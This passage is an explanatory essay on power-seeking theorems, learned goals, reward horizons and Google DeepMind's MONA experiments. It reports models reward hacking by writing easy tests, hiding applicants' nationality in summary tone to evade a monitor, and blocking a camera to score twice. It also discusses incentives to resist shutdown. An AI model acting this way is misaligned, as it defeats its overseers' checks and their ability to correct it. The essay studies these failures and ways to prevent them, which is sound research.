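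Krakovna and Kramar also require that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it saw in training. The fourth step of the proof needs a condition in the other direction too, which they do not list. It is enough that training offered no way into the new region. Suppose instead that during training the agent passed a door to the new region every day without opening it, preferring a task with a discounted return of 500. A goal that gives 100 to the shutdown state behind the door fits this behaviour. After the swap, the agent could collect 100 at every step behind the door, for a return of nearly 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Leaving the door closed would then not have been optimal, so the swapped goal is outside the training-compatible set.

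The other assumption concerns the reward domain: the rewards of new states can vary independently of the rewards in training. If the learned goal is "reach the coin", its reward depends on a feature that appears in both old and new levels, and training has already fixed how much the agent values that feature. Swapping the rewards of two new states may then produce a reward function that no goal about coins or level ends could express. CoinRun illustrates why training can leave several goals open, but neither of its two goals assigns a reward to each state independently.

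### Reward as a training signal

Krakovna and Kramar allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward but still treat it as a reward function. Turner has come to doubt a more basic assumption of his earlier work, that reward expresses what a trained system wants. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that a deep learning agent will not come to value its reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that reward changes the network and is not a kind of utility function. A reward for picking up rubbish, for instance, strengthens whatever computations led the agent to recognise rubbish, look for it and put it away.

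This objection means that we can't infer directly from "most reward functions favour staying active" that "most trained agents will want to stay active". The retargetability theorem still holds, and there are still two ways to apply it.

One approach is to treat the whole training process as the decision procedure, with the reward function as its parameter. The trained network then does not have to value reward, as long as permuting the rewards changes which outcomes its policy brings about. Turner and Tadepalli already had this in mind when they compared reward to a person's reward circuitry. If someone altered that circuitry, it would presumably reinforce different activities and so change the person's priorities. It is hard to show that training responds to permuted rewards in the required way, and they have proved this only for very simple learners.

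The other is to apply the theorem to planning inside a trained agent. Turner later said that the theorems are informative about internal utility functions over an agent's own planning concepts, not about optimal policies for a reward function. On this reading, the parameters are what the agent values, and the outcomes are the ones its plans can distinguish. A designer who knows only the training reward and its discount factor knows neither. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 might plan only three steps ahead, or might have learned to care about events years later.

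*The Veto Variable* (2026) says power-seeking has been proven or measured wherever that is currently possible, and counts learned goals among the proven cases. It also warns that Turner and Tadepalli's result concerns tendencies across objectives, "not facts about any fixed agent". For learned goals, the word "proven" needs to be qualified by the assumptions that rewards are non-negative, shutdown is rewarded only once and the goal is chosen at random.

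*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results which need substantial premises about final goals or the environment give only limited support to Bostrom's claim, which covers a wide range of goals. The paper offers its own formal account of power and instrumental convergence, and concludes that the claim has some truth but may predict little about what future agents do. It adds that the claim should be more predictive when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Such a chance would put far more outcomes within an agent's reach, but an agent whose utility function could assign any value to any sequence of its own actions could still be as likely to decline the chance as to take it.

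## Which reward domain and horizon do real objectives have?

People usually give AI systems objectives about results in the world, so theorems about states or outcomes are the natural ones to consider first. But many objectives also concern how the system acts, and some depend only on the text it writes. The horizon is harder to establish. Developers choose how many steps of reward a training algorithm adds up, but this choice doesn't determine how far into the future the trained system's goals extend.

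### Results, conduct and the future

Turner's case for results rests on his earlier point that people give agents structured goals, not random preferences over sequences of actions. In the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, he challenged ofer to write a reward function over Pac-Man states that makes an optimal player with γ close to 1 begin by circling the level counterclockwise. He said such functions provably exist but seem hard to specify. If the state includes a log of the player's moves, the reward function can be written in one line.

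A designer who wanted the player to circle the level would therefore reward the moves. Turner's argument covers objectives such as fetching coffee, where the designer cares about the coffee and not the route, but not rules such as "never lie to a customer", which govern the system's actions.

In a comment on *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that instrumental convergence follows from any preference about the future, unless the agent also cares about something else that overrides it. He is answering the post's question of why language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). He says their training gives them a preference for being helpful, harmless and honest in the future as well as now.

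On this view, an agent that only wants to tell the truth right now has no reason to protect itself. But Byrnes thinks that a mind with no preferences about the future would not be smart, so he expects capable agents to have some. They can also have other kinds of preferences, because an agent can want anything it has a concept of, including following norms or being a certain kind of person. Some people expect even a weak concern for the distant future to override a strong concern for acting well as an agent grows smarter and more reflective. Byrnes is sceptical and says he has seen no great argument for this.

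A mixed objective of this kind is easy to calculate for the machine with the OFF button. (None of the sources does so.) Suppose the utility of each observation history is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best of the eight histories after ON is worth 8/9 on average, and the blank one after OFF is worth 1/2. Now add a liking for the act of pressing ON, which is uniform between −k and k, so that a negative number is a dislike. If k is at least 1, ON is optimal with probability

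1/2 + 7/(36k)

This is about 69 per cent for k = 1 and 52 per cent for k = 10, compared with 89 per cent for an agent that doesn't care which button it presses. Preferences about conduct weaken the tendency but don't reverse it, as long as likes and dislikes are equally probable.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests something similar in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, he reasons, it is as likely to be averse to seeking power as attracted to it, so such agents might still lean towards power on balance. But developers try to make one of the two more likely. If they gave every agent in the example a dislike of 0.5 for pressing ON, the share that presses it would fall to about 39 per cent.

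### What a count of permuted goals can predict

Thorstad objects to any inference from permuted goals to behaviour, whatever domain the goals have, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. In his example, he meets an old lady and could help her across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, 18 give a crime the highest value. That does not mean he has a three-in-four chance of committing a crime, and adding more possible crimes to the list would raise the fraction without making him more dangerous.

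Perhaps counting is meant to show that an agent with harmless values was lucky, because slightly different training could have given it other values. Thorstad replies that Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training, so it can't show how easily other values could have arisen. He expects a superintelligent agent to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its training data is far from perfect.

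He also distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

The best reply to Thorstad is that a count represents our ignorance about an agent's goals. If we have no idea which outcomes an agent prefers, we have no reason to think it assigns the high number to one outcome rather than another, so every permutation is equally likely from our point of view. Thorstad's example seems absurd because we know a lot about how people come to have their values. Engineers know less about what a new kind of system has learned, and they may have to decide whether to deploy it before they find out. Tarsney remarks that the precise probabilities hardly matter for worries about catastrophe, since a 50/50 chance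 that the first superintelligent agent tends to seek power would be more than enough to justify them.

Engineers are never completely ignorant, which weakens this reply. They choose the training data and watch how the system behaves, and training does not draw goals uniformly. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of actual future agents as anything close to random.

Learning one fact about an agent's preferences can reverse a majority. Suppose the OFF-button agent cares only about the final screen, which can be blank, 0 or 1. As before, ON is best in four of the six strict rankings of these screens. If tests show that the agent prefers a blank screen to a 0, three rankings remain: blank-0-1, blank-1-0 and 1-blank-0. ON is best only in the last.

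The effect is much smaller when there are many outcomes and each has its own independent utility. Suppose there are N histories after ON and one, the blank history, after OFF, and tests show that the agent prefers the blank history to m of the N. OFF is then optimal with probability (m + 1)/(N + 1). With ten bits there are 1,024 active histories, so 100 such tests raise the probability that OFF is optimal from about 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent. But if the agent has learned the general rule that any blank screen is better than any lit one, a few tests might be enough to teach it about all 1,024 histories.

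Thorstad and the defenders of counting therefore disagree largely about how widely trained values generalise. Thorstad points to the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused and explained why. This is evidence that the model can recognise the right answer when asked, but it is weaker evidence about what a system will do in the middle of a long task when nobody has raised the question.

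### Utility over final outcomes

Tarsney wants a version of instrumental convergence that assumes less about goals than the earlier theorems do, so he drops the discounted sum of rewards and uses decision trees. At each branching point, either the agent chooses a branch or one is selected at random, and every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. The agent has a utility for each outcome and maximises expected utility. There are no rewards along the way and no γ, so a longer path doesn't lower the agent's utility unless the outcome includes the path's length.

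He expresses ignorance about goals through three conditions on the probability distribution that generates the utility function:

- Every permutation of a set of utilities over the outcomes is equally likely.
- No region of possible utility functions has probability zero.
- The agent almost surely isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

He doesn't require the utilities to be independent or uniform. An agent's power then depends on the lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. Tarsney proves results for four ways in which one situation, A, can offer more power than another, B:

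| How A compares with B | What an agent with random utilities does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | More likely to choose A |
| From any lottery in B, A lets the agent shift probability in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| A offers more after some relabelling of the outcomes | At least as likely to choose A |
| After a relabelling, A lets the agent shift probability in every direction from any lottery in B | More likely to choose A |

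These results recover much of the older argument. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, staying alive gives it every option that death does and usually more. Free information also never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. If A lets the agent shift probability in every direction, an agent that isn't indifferent between outcomes will accept at least a small risk of something it dislikes in order to reach A.

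Tarsney's framework drops discounted reward, which settles the horizon, but it doesn't settle the domain because it doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. At the OFF-button machine, his random agent is at least as likely to press ON as OFF if the outcomes are final screens, but equally likely to press either if every sequence of presses is a separate outcome.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. With four outcomes, his proof compares these two options:

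- *Remove*: the agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other three has probability 1/3.
- *Boost*: the agent picks one outcome to have probability 1/2, and each of the other three has probability 1/6.

| Utilities of the four outcomes | Remove | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| One is worth 0, three are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses Remove to rule out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses Boost to make the one good outcome more likely. Permuting an agent's utilities doesn't change its choice, since it prefers the same option under all four members of the orbit. To predict the choice, we need to know how utilities are distributed. If they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent is equally likely to prefer either option, because replacing every utility u with 1 − u reverses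 its preference without changing the distribution.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also assumes random desires, and represents them by assigning a number to each complete way the world could be. He calls an act convergent, in a weak sense, if an agent choosing from n acts has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it. He finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the agent's desires, and acts that allow more choices later. The bias against chance fits the earlier calculation for a myopic agent, where a gamble between two states was optimal less often than a state reached with certainty.

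Gallow and Tarsney agree that random goals favour having more choices later, and that this is a grain of truth in Bostrom's thesis. Tarsney treats survival, information and, more tentatively, resources as forms of power in his sense, but Gallow says that we should not give better than even odds to choices that promote the agent's survival or gain it resources. In a particular decision, surviving or gaining resources can coincide with having more choices later, but he doesn't think they are the same thing. He adds that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to secure it.

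The domain may explain part of this difference. A complete description of the world includes what the agent does, so assigning desires to worlds independently is close to letting utility vary freely over action-observation histories. In that domain, the agent in the OFF-button example had no tendency towards ON when it could keep pressing buttons after OFF, but a strong tendency when it couldn't. The bias Gallow finds towards having more choices later fits this pattern, since shutdown matters there only if it reduces the number of choices.

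### A system that only writes text

A chatbot acts only by producing text, so it is a useful test of what an objective depends on. In the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, ofer and Turner argued at length about a salesperson chatbot that ofer had proposed. They disagreed about whether the best possible text would be text that affects the world, and also about what to call instrumental convergence.

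Turner argued that no event in the world can expand or restrict the agent's ability to output text. The environment therefore has the same structure as one in which the agent fills a row of empty slots with strings, one per step. If most reward functions favoured taking over the world in the realistic description, they would also have to favour the matching strings in the row of slots, which Turner found absurd. He assumed that the agent stands outside the world it writes to and cannot be interrupted, so he asked what risks it could need to guard against.

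Ofer had in mind a state that describes the whole world atom by atom, and a reward for money actually paid. If a hack produced the payments, somebody at the bank could notice and shut down the hacked system, even though the chatbot's messages would keep appearing. The text that earns the most reward would therefore also prevent that shutdown. Ofer later took the blame for part of the confusion, because his first comment had described the state as the text of the conversation.

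A small example, not from the thread, separates the two assumptions. Suppose the chatbot sends one of four messages. One hacks the customer's computer and produces a payment. After any of the other three, the customer leaves without paying.

| What the chatbot's utility depends on | Probability that the hack is optimal |
|---|---|
| Which message it sent, with IID utilities | 1/4 |
| Whether the customer paid, with IID utilities | 1/2 |
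| Whether the customer paid, with payment always better | 1 |

Turner's argument is about utilities over messages, for which hacking is one of four equally likely choices. Ofer assumes the chatbot's objective is payment, which makes hacking certain to be optimal. Each was right about the objective he had in mind. Ofer's assumption is closer to what companies deploying such a chatbot would reward, since they want payments, although they would presumably also try to penalise hacking.

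Some objectives depend on text alone. One example, which Gallow takes from Bostrom, is a reward for printing correct digits of π, a harmless-looking goal that might lead a superintelligence to acquire unlimited resources. On Turner's assumptions, an optimal policy has no use for resources here, since it just prints the right digits. But an MDP leaves out the computation needed to follow a policy, while a real system needs hardware and time to find the digits. If the system can obtain more hardware before it has to answer, an objective about text alone can still give it a reason to act on the world. It can also have such a reason if its text can influence the computer that scores it.

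### How developers set the horizon in training

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and an algorithm makes those that lead to high reward more likely. An *episode* is one attempt at a task. For a language model, developers have to decide what counts as a step, when the episode ends and how much to discount later rewards. A step can be a single token (a word or part of a word) or a whole message. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use a broad definition in which a step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment. A long answer can then be one step, while a coding task with fifty tool calls has about fifty.

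Developers who publish their methods often use γ = 1 for language models and score an answer once, at the end. Discounting each token would be awkward because, with γ = 0.99 per token, a reward that comes 1,000 tokens later counts for 0.00004 of its value. Discounting would also make a short answer worth more than an equally good long one.

With γ = 1, the horizon is the end of the episode, because only rewards within the episode count, and they count in full. This resembles the earlier planner that sums undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. If each training episode ends after one answer, the objective does not reward the model for preparing for the next conversation. But if a long task gives reward only on completion, a system shut down halfway gets none, so the training objective favours staying active until the task is done.

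How developers calculate the score also determines the reward domain, as it did for the OFF-button machine. A grader that reads the whole transcript can reward any action, while one that just runs the finished program can reward only the result.

### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind shortened the training horizon to prevent *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that scores well in a way the designers would not want. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action only on its immediate reward, which is equivalent to γ = 0. To keep the system useful, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later. The overseer must judge this from the plan, not from what happens afterwards.

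They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, with the same rewards for both methods. In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a score from 0 to 1 for valid and correct tests, and another for the share of tests its code passed. The first score did not reward tests for covering difficult cases. Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests that bad code could pass. MONA got a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

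This set-up also shows why the horizon has to be exactly one step. Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 1, but the model's code would pass all the easy tests and only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. The total is 1 + γ for easy tests and 1 + 0.6γ for thorough ones, so easy tests are better at every γ above zero. At γ = 0 the two are tied, and training no longer favours the easy tests. As in the earlier corridor example, when the near-term rewards are equal, even a heavily discounted later reward determines which option is better.

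In another setting, the same kind of model assessed invented loan applications. It first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, and then decide using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, but their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance stayed much the same, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

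The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in a second box. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the extra steps subtract at most 0.5 while the second box adds 1. An undiscounted agent therefore always gets more reward by blocking the camera if it has time to push in both boxes. Farquhar and colleagues found that a fully myopic agent left the camera alone, and that agents with longer horizons learned to block it. When they added noise to the overseer's judgements, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well.

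Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the numbers for a neural network in this setting and adds a test in which the overseer is itself a trained model:

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best trained overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

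The figures for ordinary training and the perfect overseer come from data that the original team released, so they are not an independent replication. The result for the trained overseer is new but weak. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and it mostly failed at the task. It could barely push a box into a hole, so it had little chance to discover a more complicated trick. His overseer also has to recognise the hack, because it subtracts points for actions that it predicts will lead to hacking. MONA's main attraction is that it works without an overseer that can recognise the hack.

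The overseer's judgement determines whether the short horizon has any effect. MONA rewards the agent immediately for future prospects, like the earlier reward function that made a short-sighted Pac-Man act patiently, but it bases this reward on what the overseer expects. If the overseer's approval reflected the true value of a blocked camera under the flawed reward, the myopic agent would block the camera too. Farquhar and colleagues observed this in the loan setting. When they based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of a model actually made from each summary, the agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries.

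### What a short training horizon says about learned goals

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their method, the training objective gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its present action. The proof is about the training objective, and the researchers say it doesn't guarantee how the trained model will behave. A model may carry out long-term reward hacks that this training never encouraged if developers have instilled a "character" in it.

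In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality because they got a sign wrong. With ordinary training, the model still avoided mentioning nationality despite this reward, and hid it in the tone of the summary. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, which affected what it tried out. This fits Turner's later view that reward changes a network without becoming the network's goal.

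Training on short-term rewards can also produce behaviour organised over a long period. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn to predict one token at a time and yet write coherent paragraphs. In the comments on *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, Byrnes similarly suggests that people almost exclusively do things that feel rewarding immediately, but that making a sensible long-term plan, or taking its first step, can itself feel rewarding. For example, someone saving for a house gets approval from others long before buying it.

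A short horizon also leaves many goals untested. Suppose engineers train an agent on the OFF-button machine, end every episode after the first press and reward ON. An agent whose only goal is to press ON will earn full reward, and so will one whose goal is for the final screen to show a 1, so the engineers can't tell them apart in training. If they later install a switch that can blank the screen after ON, only the agent with the goal about the final screen has a reason to disable the switch.

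Training on long episodes doesn't establish that an agent has long-term goals either. An agent trained on thousand-step tasks may have learned to care about the result, or it may have learned to take whichever step looks right at each point. To find out how far ahead its goals reach, engineers would have to test whether it gives up anything now for benefits that arrive after its training episodes would have ended.
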